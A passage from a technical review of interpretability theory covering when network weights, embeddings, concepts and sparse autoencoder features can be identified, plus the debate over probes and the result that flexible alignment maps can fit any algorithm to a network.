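|---|---|---|
| Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* | Layers never get wider | An explicit network whose weights are unique up to order and scale |
| Grigsby and colleagues | No layer narrower than the input | A set of positive volume without hidden symmetries |
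| Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* | Input and hidden layers at least two wide | An open set of identifiable weights |

According to Grillo and Montúfar, Phuong and Lampert's proof compares their network only with others whose weights are in general position, while Grillo and Montúfar's result covers all weights of the given architecture. The word "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, not weight settings. They also constructed an open set of networks whose weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no neuron can be removed. Removing superfluous neurons is therefore not enough to make a ReLU network identifiable.

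Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often hidden symmetries occur in randomly initialised networks by counting the independent ways in which small changes to the weights alter the function. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has nine weights and biases, but the count can be at most seven because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. A count below the maximum indicates a hidden symmetry. Their estimates suggest that the probability of having no hidden symmetries falls towards 0 with depth and rises towards 1 as the input dimension and width increase together. They didn't measure this probability in trained networks.

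Zhang and Bölcskei characterised all the ways in which ReLU networks, including those of different depths, can be equivalent. They translate each network into a formula of Łukasiewicz logic, which allows truth values anywhere between 0 and 1. Apart from some degenerate cases, two networks agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when one formula can be rewritten as the other using the axioms of this logic, extended to handle non-integer weights. For example, one axiom states that the larger of x and y equals both y + ρ(x − y) and x + ρ(y − x), where ρ is the ReLU function. In tanh networks, by contrast, every redundancy comes from the sign flip and acts within a single layer.

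All these results assume exact knowledge of the function, usually at every input. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier et al., 2021) requires two networks to compute the same function only on a given region, but both must then satisfy geometric conditions there. A finite set of queries can't rule out a difference at other inputs.

### Why the weights do not select an algorithm

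A researcher with access to a model's files doesn't need to infer its weights from input-output behaviour. But the weights don't specify how to group activations into the variables of an algorithm, or how much detail the algorithm should include.

Suppose a network has two binary inputs and a hidden neuron with the value h = x₁ + 2x₂. Its output is ρ(h − 2), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. We could say that the network computes a number from 0 to 3 and checks whether it exceeds 2, or that it stores both bits and then computes their AND. Each value of h corresponds to exactly one pair of bits, so both accounts predict the same output if we replace h with its value from another input, and nothing more we could learn about the weights would distinguish them.

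We could prefer one account because it has fewer variables, or because we want to edit the two bits separately, but that preference doesn't come from the network. There can also be more than two accounts to choose from. Méloux and colleagues found many valid algorithms for individual small networks.

### Equal probabilities and linear maps

Output probabilities constrain the last hidden layer of a network much more than they constrain its weights. Many classifiers and language models share the same final step. The network turns the input x into a vector f(x) with M entries, the embedding, and each possible output y has a vector g(y), the unembedding. The probability of y is

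p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models always give the same probabilities, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the outputs are diverse enough. Let the models be (f, g) and (f\*, g\*).

1. For two outputs a and b, divide p(a|x) by p(b|x) and take the logarithm. The sum cancels, and the log-odds are (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).
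2. Equal probabilities imply equal log-odds, so (g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g\*(a) − g\*(b))·f\*(x).
3. Repeat this for M pairs of outputs. Put the M differences of unembeddings into the columns of a matrix L for one model and L\* for the other. The M equations then become Lᵀf(x) = L\*ᵀf\*(x).
4. The diversity condition is that we can choose the pairs so that L and L\* are invertible. Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives f(x) = Af\*(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L\*ᵀ. Neither matrix depends on x, so the same A works for every input.

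The condition requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models usually have enough. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and far fewer embedding dimensions. A classifier with ten classes can satisfy the condition only if its last hidden layer has at most nine dimensions.

The theorem can't be strengthened to a smaller class of maps without further assumptions. For any invertible matrix A, replacing f(x) with Af(x) and g(y) with (Aᵀ)⁻¹g(y) leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, suppose two inputs have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an output has the unembedding (2, 1). The map that sends (u, v) to (u + v, v) changes the embeddings to (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the unembedding becomes (2, −1). The inner products of the two embeddings with the unembedding stay at 2 and 1, but the angle between the embeddings shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees.

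A general linear map therefore doesn't preserve angles, lengths, distances, nearest neighbours or the role of an individual coordinate. So output probabilities can't determine whether two concepts have perpendicular directions in the last layer, or the angles used to describe interference in superposition. The map does preserve whether one embedding is the midpoint of two others, whether two differences between embeddings are equal, and whether a flat boundary can separate two groups of inputs. A linear classifier trained on one model's embeddings has an exact counterpart for the other model.

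Roeder and colleagues also tested how close real training comes to this ideal. They trained a word-embedding model twice with two-dimensional representations, and a linear map closely aligned the two sets of embeddings. In their experiments, agreement improved with more data, larger networks and longer training. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that such agreement differs from recovering the true factors behind the data, which requires further assumptions.

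### Nearly equal probabilities

Two training runs almost never produce exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi found in *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity through Identifiability* that models with similar, nearly optimal losses can have very different representations. In a follow-up, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that this can happen even when the models' probabilities are almost identical.

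A small version of the construction has four labels, A, B, C and D, whose unembeddings have length r and point in the directions 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Every input has an embedding of length 1 that points in the direction of its correct label. A second model swaps the directions of B and C, for both embeddings and unembeddings. No linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's. The embeddings for A and C are opposite in the first model but perpendicular in the second, and a linear map would have to keep them opposite.

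With r = 10, both models give the correct label a probability of about 0.9999. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, is only about 0.0005 and tends to zero as r grows, even though the embeddings never change. The models still differ on the unlikely labels. For an input of class A, the log-odds of B against C are 10 in the original model and −10 in the other. The proof of linear identifiability uses these log-odds in full, but they barely affect the KL divergence because it weights each label by its probability.

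In a numerical version of the general construction, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the best-matching directions of the two representations stayed at or below 0.001. Similarly, if each input in a dataset has a single label, two models can both have a training loss arbitrarily close to zero without having linearly related representations.

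The networks that Nielsen and colleagues trained are a weaker case. They were image classifiers with ten classes and a two-dimensional last layer. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the average correlation between the representations was 0.55. These networks show that similar performance can come with different representations, but their output probabilities were far from equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Having only two dimensions also forces the ten clusters into some arrangement around a circle, which larger representations don't require.

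Nielsen and colleagues obtained a guarantee by defining another distance between models, which measures how much their suitably scaled log-probabilities differ across inputs and labels. Unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no correlation. The comparison uses Lᵀf(x), the vector of log-odds from step 3, so it doesn't depend on the choice of linear map.

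The guarantee is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for 1,000 dimensions. The image classifiers were about 1.55 apart, so the bound is uninformative for them. In a synthetic task with two-dimensional inputs, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations on average, including where the bound was uninformative.

There is also evidence that practical models often agree more closely than in the worst case. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) relaxes exact identifiability to allow a small error, and reports that this weaker property holds in off-the-shelf pre-trained models. Independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent directions, could resolve the remaining linear ambiguity in practice.

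The theorems of Roeder and Nielsen and their colleagues apply to the embedding and unembedding that directly produce the output. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. Equal outputs alone are not enough to establish it, because networks of different depths, such as the two at the start of this section, may not have corresponding layers to compare.

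## Conditions under which concepts and sparse features can be recovered

Output probabilities determine a network's last layer only up to a linear map. A researcher who can read the network's activations doesn't have to infer them from these probabilities, but still has to find the directions in activation space that correspond to separate concepts. Activations alone may not be enough for this, however many we collect.

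### The rotation problem

Suppose a network stores the strengths z₁ and z₂ of two concepts along perpendicular axes, and the strengths are independent standard Gaussian variables. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. If we rotate the axes by any angle, the new coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians, so we cannot tell the true axes from the rotated ones using the data alone.

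Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions with uncorrelated coordinates. It solves the rotation problem if z₁ and z₂ have different variances and the network stores the concepts along perpendicular directions. If the directions may be at any angle, we can rescale the data until the variances are equal, and the rotation problem returns.

Unlike the Gaussian pair, independent non-Gaussian variables can become dependent when rotated. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that the data fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated but not independent, because u reaches its maximum of √2 only when z₁ and z₂ are both 1, which makes v equal 0. The kurtosis (the fourth moment after scaling to unit variance) also depends on direction. It is 1.8 along the true axes and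 2.4 along the diagonals, whereas for the Gaussian pair it is 3 in every direction.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the data's coordinates are independent. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) applied ICA's uniqueness theorem to explanations of trained networks. The theorem assumes that the concepts' strengths are independent, that at most one of them is Gaussian, and that the activations are an invertible linear function of the strengths. Any linear map that makes the coordinates independent then recovers the concepts up to order and scale. The theorem allows only one Gaussian because two independent Gaussians, scaled to equal variance, remain independent under any rotation, so the original directions can't be identified.

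### Correlated concepts

Concepts in images are rarely independent. In an example from Leemann and colleagues, an image classifier mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most jack-o'-lanterns in its data had dark backgrounds. A useful explanation would separate the dark background from the lantern, but ICA can't guarantee that separation when the two usually occur together.

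In one set-up, an unknown process g turns K components z into an image x = g(z), and the trained encoder f turns the image into an embedding e with K entries. The embedding must be a linear function of the components, so that e = Dz for some invertible matrix D. The task is to find a matrix M such that Me = PSz, where P reorders the components and S rescales them.

Leemann and colleagues replace independence with conditions on the Jacobian of g, which lists how fast each pixel (row) changes with each component (column). Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) requires that no two columns are non-zero in the same row. A small change to one component then affects only pixels that no other component affects, although these pixels may differ from image to image. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) only requires the columns to be orthogonal, so two components may affect the same pixels if the products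 of their effects sum to zero across pixels. Both criteria also require that the encoder's output not change when the image changes in a way the components couldn't have caused. We then look for an M that makes the rows of the transformed encoder's Jacobian disjoint (for DMA) or orthogonal (for IMA).

For example, an image with two pixels, z₁ and z₂, might have the embedding (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂). The gradients of the two entries with respect to the pixels are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both entries depend on both pixels, so they don't meet DMA's criterion. The only coordinates that do are z₁ and z₂, up to order and scale. Correlation between z₁ and z₂ doesn't affect this result, because it depends on the gradients and not on how often different pixel values occur.

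The mixed embedding passes IMA's test because (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. This is a new form of the rotation problem, so the theorem for IMA requires a second image where the relative effects of the components are different. Suppose that in another image the first pixel changes twice as fast with z₁. The slopes of the embedding are then (½, 1) and (½, −1), whose dot product is ¼ − 1 = −¾, so the mixture fails the test. With more components, each component must have a different ratio between its effects at the two images.

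Leemann and colleagues first checked the theorems on two artificial datasets. In one, the components affect disjoint pixels but their effects always have the same size, and only DMA recovered them perfectly. In the other, the effects overlap but are orthogonal and vary in size, and only IMA succeeded.

They then trained networks on Shapes3D, a dataset of simple scenes that vary in six properties, including floor colour, background colour and object size. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the recovered directions match the true components one-to-one.

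| Network and data | Original axes | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, floor and background colour correlated | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| Classifier, no correlation | 0.286 | 0.343 | 0.652 | 0.266 | 0.369 |
| Classifier, same two colours correlated | 0.247 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.333 | 0.392 |

The classifier results fit the theory well, since ICA scores far higher than the other methods when the components are independent but no longer scores highest when they are correlated. Across four types of autoencoder and three correlated pairs, DMA had the best score in 11 of 12 cases. In a further test with Gaussian components, DMA and IMA outscored the autoencoder's own axes by 0.145 on average for correlations up to 0.85, while ICA did not improve on them. The advantage is less consistent with other measures and datasets. On images of a robot arm, for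 example, DMA lowered one autoencoder's score on the SAP measure from 0.151 to 0.071.

None of the trained networks came close to a perfect score. Leemann and colleagues attribute this partly to components that the networks encode non-linearly, which no matrix M can recover. In one autoencoder, no method could separate shape from size, probably for this reason.

The last test used a classifier of bird photographs from the CUB dataset, with a 512-dimensional embedding. The true components are unknown, so Leemann and colleagues correlated the discovered concepts with attributes that people had annotated. The first DMA concept, for example, ranks birds from black to white. Over the 30 best concepts, the average correlation was 0.559 for DMA, 0.535 for IMA, 0.440 for PCA and 0.390 for ICA, but for the single best concept, PCA scored higher than DMA (0.789 versus 0.701). ConceptSHAP, a method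 with no identifiability guarantee, averaged 0.545 over 30 concepts, almost the same as DMA. These results suggest that DMA finds interpretable directions, but they can't confirm that those directions are the true components.

### What sparse data determine

All of these methods return at most as many directions as the embedding has dimensions. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, so the matrix D has no inverse, and recovering the features requires a different assumption, which for SAEs is sparsity.

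Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, write the activations as X = HV. Each row of X is the activation vector of one token, each of the n rows of V is a feature direction, and H contains the strength of every feature in every token. Only X is known. They impose the following conditions:

1. Strengths are never negative. Otherwise one could flip a feature's direction along with the sign of its strength.
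2. Each token contains at most s features, where s stays fixed as n grows.
3. The average strength of a feature, over the tokens that contain it, stays above a fixed minimum.
4. Features rarely occur together. For any two features, the share of the first one's tokens that also contain the second must be far below 1/√n. With 10,000 features, this means far below 1%.
5. Different features have nearly perpendicular directions, with cosines that tend to zero as n grows.

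The last condition is compatible with superposition in large spaces. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 review by Shi, Li and colleagues, gives the standard lower bound on the largest overlap between unit vectors, which is only about 0.03 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. Three features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, however, have cosines of −½ and violate the condition.

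The fourth condition is more demanding, because many concepts are nested. Suppose every token with the feature "poodle" also has the feature "dog", at equal strength. Activations for poodles then point along v_dog + v_poodle, and activations for other dogs along v_dog. We could also say that poodles have a single feature whose direction is v_dog + v_poodle. The theorem covers neither description, because the first violates the fourth condition ("poodle" never occurs without "dog") and the second violates the fifth (the directions for poodles and other dogs have a cosine of 0.71).

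Chen and colleagues proved that, when all the conditions hold, the feature directions are unique up to order, scale and a small error, except that another valid description may split a feature into several narrower ones whose weighted sum has the original direction. The directions are otherwise determined because the average of all the tokens that contain one feature points almost exactly along that feature's direction. That feature contributes to every term in the average, while any other contributes to only a tiny share. In practice nobody knows which tokens to average, but the theorem is only about the data, not about an SAE or any training.

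### What training finds

Chen and colleagues' second theorem is about training a considerably simplified SAE, and it assumes that the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors. Gradient descent changes only the directions of the latents (the SAE's hidden units). The latents all have the same fixed bias, and their outputs are so small that they don't affect one another. After a constant number of steps, with high probability, every feature has at least one latent whose direction almost matches its own.

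This requires three more conditions. First, all features must be roughly equally common. Second, the bias must make each latent fire somewhat more often than a feature occurs, but not too often. With 10,000 features, 1,000 dimensions and three equally strong features per token, a latent may fire on between about 0.01% and 0.2% of tokens. Third, the SAE must be very wide. It needs roughly n · (1/p)ˢ latents, where n is the number of features, p is the share of tokens on which a latent fires, and s is the number of equally strong features per token. For n = 384, s = 3 and p = 1%, that is 384 million latents.

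In simulations where Chen and colleagues let the latents interact, at most about three latents per feature were enough, far fewer than the theorem requires. Once one latent has learned a feature, the remaining reconstruction error no longer contains that feature, so the other latents move towards something else. The theorem doesn't account for this effect. It also guarantees only that every feature has a latent, and some latents may not match any feature. With millions of latents and a few hundred features, we would still need a way to tell which latents to trust.

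The simulations support the co-occurrence condition. With 256 features in 48 dimensions, the threshold 1/√n is 1/16, and the share of recovered features dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached it. The basic algorithm also recovered far fewer rare features once they were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones. A variant that assigns different firing rates to different groups of latents recovered rare features better. Chen and colleagues also applied this variant to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its latents were more consistent across random seeds than those of a standard method, though consistency alone doesn't show that they match the true features.

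### What minimises the reconstruction loss

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask which SAEs have the lowest reconstruction error, regardless of how training reaches them. They assume that each feature is independently zero with probability S and that the activation vector is h = Wx, where x contains the feature strengths. The SAE computes ReLU(Ah) and multiplies the result by Aᵀ to reconstruct h. It has no bias and no penalty for using many latents.

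For features that share dimensions as opposite pairs or polygons, they derive that latents along the true directions (A = Wᵀ) minimise the error, but these latents may not return the true strengths. Suppose the second and third of three features have opposite directions, and the strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The opposite pair largely cancels, and the latents return 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first.

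Part of this loss would occur with any method that uses only the activations, not just with SAEs. The strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same activation vector as 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activations can't determine which set is correct.

Cui and colleagues proved that an SAE can recover the strengths fully as S tends to 1, provided that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. In this limit, almost every input with any active feature has just one. S must be very close to 1 for this to hold. With 200 features and S = 0.99, an active feature has an 86% chance of occurring with at least one other. To reduce this chance to 1%, S would have to be about 0.99995.

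They also state that the true directions are the unique solution in this limit when there are as many latents as features, but this fails in some cases. For example, suppose four features in a plane point along the two axes and their opposites. Four latents along the diagonals also reconstruct every activation perfectly, because each diagonal and its opposite together reproduce the full coordinate in that direction. But a single active feature then activates two latents. This is the rotation problem again, and sparse features don't remove it unless a constraint makes the latents sparse too. Allowing only one active latent, for example, would rule out the diagonals. For three features at 120 degrees, four latents along perpendicular axes even have a lower error than latents along the true directions whenever features can occur together.

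The condition on overlaps further limits where the theorems apply, because at most 2m non-zero vectors in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps. Cui and colleagues tested 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the condition can hold only if the network drops at least 160 of them. The average number of true features that activated the same latent fell as S increased. This trend agrees with the theory, but the experiment doesn't test the theorems.

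These results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who allow several active features per token but try to recover only the features' directions. They also require the directions to be nearly perpendicular, which keeps interference small. Cui and colleagues consider arrangements with strong interference and try to recover the features' exact strengths as well. Their partial remedy is to give more weight to the activation dimensions that mix fewer features. They tested this on a small language model by having another model predict the latents' activity from verbal descriptions, and its accuracy rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. That accuracy measures how easy the latents are to describe, so it can't establish whether they match the model's features.

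### Matching directions and causal effects

Researchers often count a feature as recovered if some latent's direction closely matches the feature's. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) tested whether such latents also respond to the feature and affect the output. The test network compressed 32 sparse features into 8 dimensions, representing 22 of them and dropping the other 10.

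Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents that keep only the k largest activations on each input. One had k = 4, and another, deliberately poor one had k = 13. Bal matched each feature to the latent with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, and counted a similarity of 0.90 or more as recovery. Bal then tested whether the latent fires when only that feature is present, whether switching the latent off lowers the feature's output, and whether forcing it on raises that output.

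In the good SAE, all 22 features counted as recovered, but two of the matched latents never fired for their feature. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired for theirs. Bal's abstract presents this 77% as a share of the recovered features, but only about a tenth of the features in the poor SAE passed the threshold, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. When Bal repeated the experiment with fully deterministic training, 18 features passed in the poor SAE, and three of their latents never fired. In the good SAE, two of the 22 latents again never fired. Bal attributes the changed counts to different numerical settings, but the increase from about a tenth of the features to 18 of 22 is far larger than the variation across the three original seeds, so the rates for the poor SAE are weak evidence.

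All five silent latents in the repeated run's two SAEs came from pairs of features with almost exactly opposite directions. For example, the good SAE has one latent for the shared axis of features 1 and 8. Because the SAE passes on only positive values, that latent fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. The matching ignored signs, so it counted the latent as a nearly perfect match for both features. A comparison that took signs into account would have rejected all five matches to silent latents.

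These latents were silent but could still be used for steering. Forcing the shared latent to a negative value raised the output for feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs, although monitoring that latent would never detect the feature. Anyone using a latent therefore needs to check that it fires before relying on it as a detector, and to test the intervention before relying on it for steering.

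Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative example prompts each. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine with the estimated concept direction was at least 0.5. One of these latents never fired, but seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The SAE may have too few separate directions, or the estimated concept directions may be inaccurate because they were based on so few prompts.

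### Assumptions nobody has tested in real models

We can apply a recovery theorem to a language model only if we know that the model's activations meet the theorem's conditions, or that small violations don't matter. According to Shi and colleagues, no trained network has a known and independently justified list of features. Without such a list, nobody can measure how often the true features occur together or how much their directions overlap. We also don't know how many recoverable features per dimension any layer of a trained network holds.

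Even the form of the features is uncertain. The theorems assume that each feature is one direction with a strength, but Shi and colleagues describe language models that arrange the days of the week and the months in circles within two-dimensional subspaces. Each circle may be a single two-dimensional feature or several correlated one-dimensional features that the layer has compressed. An SAE would return a list of directions in either case. If a feature develops over several layers, an SAE trained on one layer can detect only the form it takes at that layer.

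Board games can partly substitute for a known list of features, because the state of the board is known. In a comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, SAEs trained on a chess-playing network scored 0.48 on coverage of board properties, against 0.98 for classifiers trained with labels on the same activations. The activations therefore contained this information, but the SAEs captured only part of it. In one synthetic dataset with 3,200 known directions, an SAE explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions, whereas recovery was almost complete with a different data generator and matching rule. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee recovery, even when the data do consist of sparse features.

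## Flexible alignment maps and the matching of any algorithm to any network

The classifiers that recovered board properties from the chess network are probes, small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A probe may succeed because the network represents the property, or because the probe works it out from other information. For instance, if the activations list the square of every piece, a strong probe could learn to calculate whether a king is in check, even if the network never does so. Alignment maps raise the same doubt because researchers train them too.

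### The dispute over probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only predict them by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

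| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large one can memorise random tags nearly as well. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to tell which word is present.

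Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property, which is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. Every probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and more accurate predictions give a tighter bound, so they argue for using the best probe one can train. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding the property.

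Pimentel and colleagues point out that, under this definition, if a language model gives every word in every sentence its own activation vector, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentences. The same would be true of an untrained network that never gave two inputs the same vector. Mutual information therefore can't show what training has added, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

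They also proposed their own control, which compares the activations with a representation of the word alone. For parts of speech, the language model BERT beat this control in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later argued that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent, provided the control is random. Researchers still use control tasks. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares its probes with control probes that can succeed only by recognising a position in a chain of reasoning.

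An interchange intervention has to change the network's output in the predicted way, while a probe only reads activations, so interventions seemed to offer a way to settle this dispute. But the alignment map φ determines which activations the intervention inserts, and a flexible enough φ can itself perform the algorithm's computation.

### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues proved that this is always possible under five assumptions:

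1. The set of possible inputs is countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, and for each possible output, some activation vector makes the network return that output without a tie.
4. The network is large enough. We can assign a separate neuron to each of the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and every layer still has at least one spare neuron.
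5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the same task is a causal abstraction of the network. Each layer has an invertible map φ under which every interchange intervention produces the output that the algorithm predicts, so IIA is 100%. The theorem covers interventions that insert values some input can produce, which is the kind the usual tests use.

The assumption of distinct activations matches the one that Pimentel and colleagues made about word vectors. ReLU layers can violate it because they set all negative values to zero. But Sutter and colleagues proved that randomly weighted transformers, the architecture of most language models, satisfy it with probability one if we treat weights and activations as exact real numbers. The assumption about outputs can also fail, since a language model with a large vocabulary may be unable to produce some tokens,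 though this seems rare in practice.

### How the proof works

The network that adds three digits x, y and z illustrates the main idea. A swap from the source (4, 6, 9) into the base (1, 2, 3) should give 13 if the location holds x + y, 16 if it holds y + z, and 15 if it holds x + z. Now suppose we examine a layer with two neurons and allow φ to be any invertible function.

1. Let φ convert the activations for each input into a pair of identical labels. The input (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123), and (4, 6, 9) becomes (469, 469). This is possible because different inputs have different activations.
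2. Let the first coordinate represent the algorithm's variable and leave the second one unused. Swapping the first coordinate gives (469, 123). No input produces this pair, and it records both the source and the base.
3. Work out what the algorithm would return. If it adds x and y first, the answer is 4 + 6 + 3 = 13.
4. Find an activation vector from which the later layers return 13, and define φ⁻¹(469, 123) to be that vector.
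5. Do the same for the other mixed pairs, using a different vector each time. There are 1,000 inputs and therefore 999,000 mixed pairs. We can't run out of vectors, because if one vector gives the output 13 without a tie, so does every vector close enough to it.
6. Extend φ to the remaining activation vectors so that it stays invertible.

This map passes all million swaps. To get the same result for the hypothesis that the network adds y and z first, we choose a vector that leads to 16 in step 4. For the hypothesis that it adds x and z first, we choose one that leads to 15. The three hypotheses conflict, yet each has a map with an IIA of 100%.

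The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The spare coordinate in each layer records the algorithm's earlier variables, so the map can always compute the required answer. Even with infinitely many inputs, the mixed combinations are countable while the suitable activation vectors are uncountable, so there are always enough vectors.

The result requires only that the network represent different inputs differently and be able to produce each output. Everything specific to the algorithm is in φ, which is in effect a lookup table. The proof doesn't require φ to be continuous.

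The assumption that the network solves the task matters only when an intervention changes nothing. If the base and the source are the same input, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network returns its ordinary output, which must be correct to match the algorithm. When the swap creates a new combination, the construction can supply the right answer even if the network ordinarily gets the task wrong. Random samples rarely pair an input with itself, so a network that fails the task can still have a very high IIA.

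### Experiments on small networks

The proof gives no method for learning φ from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore fitted identity, linear and reversible-network maps and measured IIA on new interventions. The linear maps were orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations. The reversible networks become more flexible with more layers or hidden units.

Their main task was hierarchical equality. The input consists of four vectors with four numbers each, and the correct output is "true" if x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, which solved the task with over 99% accuracy, and tested three algorithms:

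- One computes both equalities and then compares them.
- Another computes only the left equality as a separate step.
- The last copies x₁ and then computes the answer in a single step.

For the two algorithms that compute equalities, IIA with linear maps was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The choice of map therefore affects whether a researcher might conclude that the two equalities are no longer separate in the third layer.

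Sutter and colleagues then applied maps to the first layer of untrained networks. With the most complex map, IIA for the algorithm with both equalities exceeded 80% in the best of five random seeds. Guessing would give about 50%, since there are only two possible outputs. As training progressed, simpler maps reached higher IIA too.

The algorithm that copies x₁ stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. A follow-up experiment suggests that this was due to a limit of the map, so it may not be evidence against the algorithm. When Sutter and colleagues trained the reversible network on 1,280,000 interventions, its IIA on those same interventions was at most 55%. When they trained it on only 1,000, its IIA on them was over 99%, so it could memorise the small set but not the large one.

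Training probably also made x₁ hard to extract. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with identical activations among 1,280,000, so the activations still contained the information about x₁. But the networks mapped inputs with the same answer close together. The closest pair with different answers was twice as far apart as the closest pair with the same answer in the input space, and about 270 times as far apart in the third layer. A map that recovers x₁ must therefore separate almost identical activation vectors.

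### Networks with a known algorithm

A second task has two natural algorithms. The input is six vectors, x₁ to x₆, and the output is (p AND q) OR (q AND r), where p means x₁ = x₂, q means x₃ = x₄, and r means x₅ = x₆. This output always equals q AND (p OR r). The "And-Or-And" algorithm computes (p AND q) and (q AND r) as its intermediate steps, while the "And-Or" algorithm computes q and (p OR r).

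Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use one of these algorithms. They assigned each variable to particular neurons in the second layer, then trained the network until swapping those neurons' activations had the effects expected under the algorithm. In networks trained to use And-Or-And, the identity and linear maps gave a perfect IIA in the second layer for And-Or-And and about 75% for And-Or. In networks trained to use And-Or, they gave a perfect IIA for And-Or and about 65% for And-Or-And. With the ten-layer reversible network as the map, the two algorithms scored almost the same in both cases.

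This is stronger evidence of a problem than the results on untrained networks, because here we know which algorithm is right. The simple maps identified it, but the conditions were favourable because training had placed the variables in separate neurons.

In networks that had only learned the task, which algorithm had the higher IIA depended on the map. With linear maps, And-Or did better, especially in later layers, where And-Or-And fell towards 50%. With one-layer reversible networks as maps, And-Or-And came close to 100% even when the map had only four hidden units, whereas And-Or never reached 100% in the second layer. With ten-layer maps, both were almost perfect everywhere. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the networks first represent the And-Or-And variables in a simple form and later in a non-linear one.

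### Language models that cannot do the task

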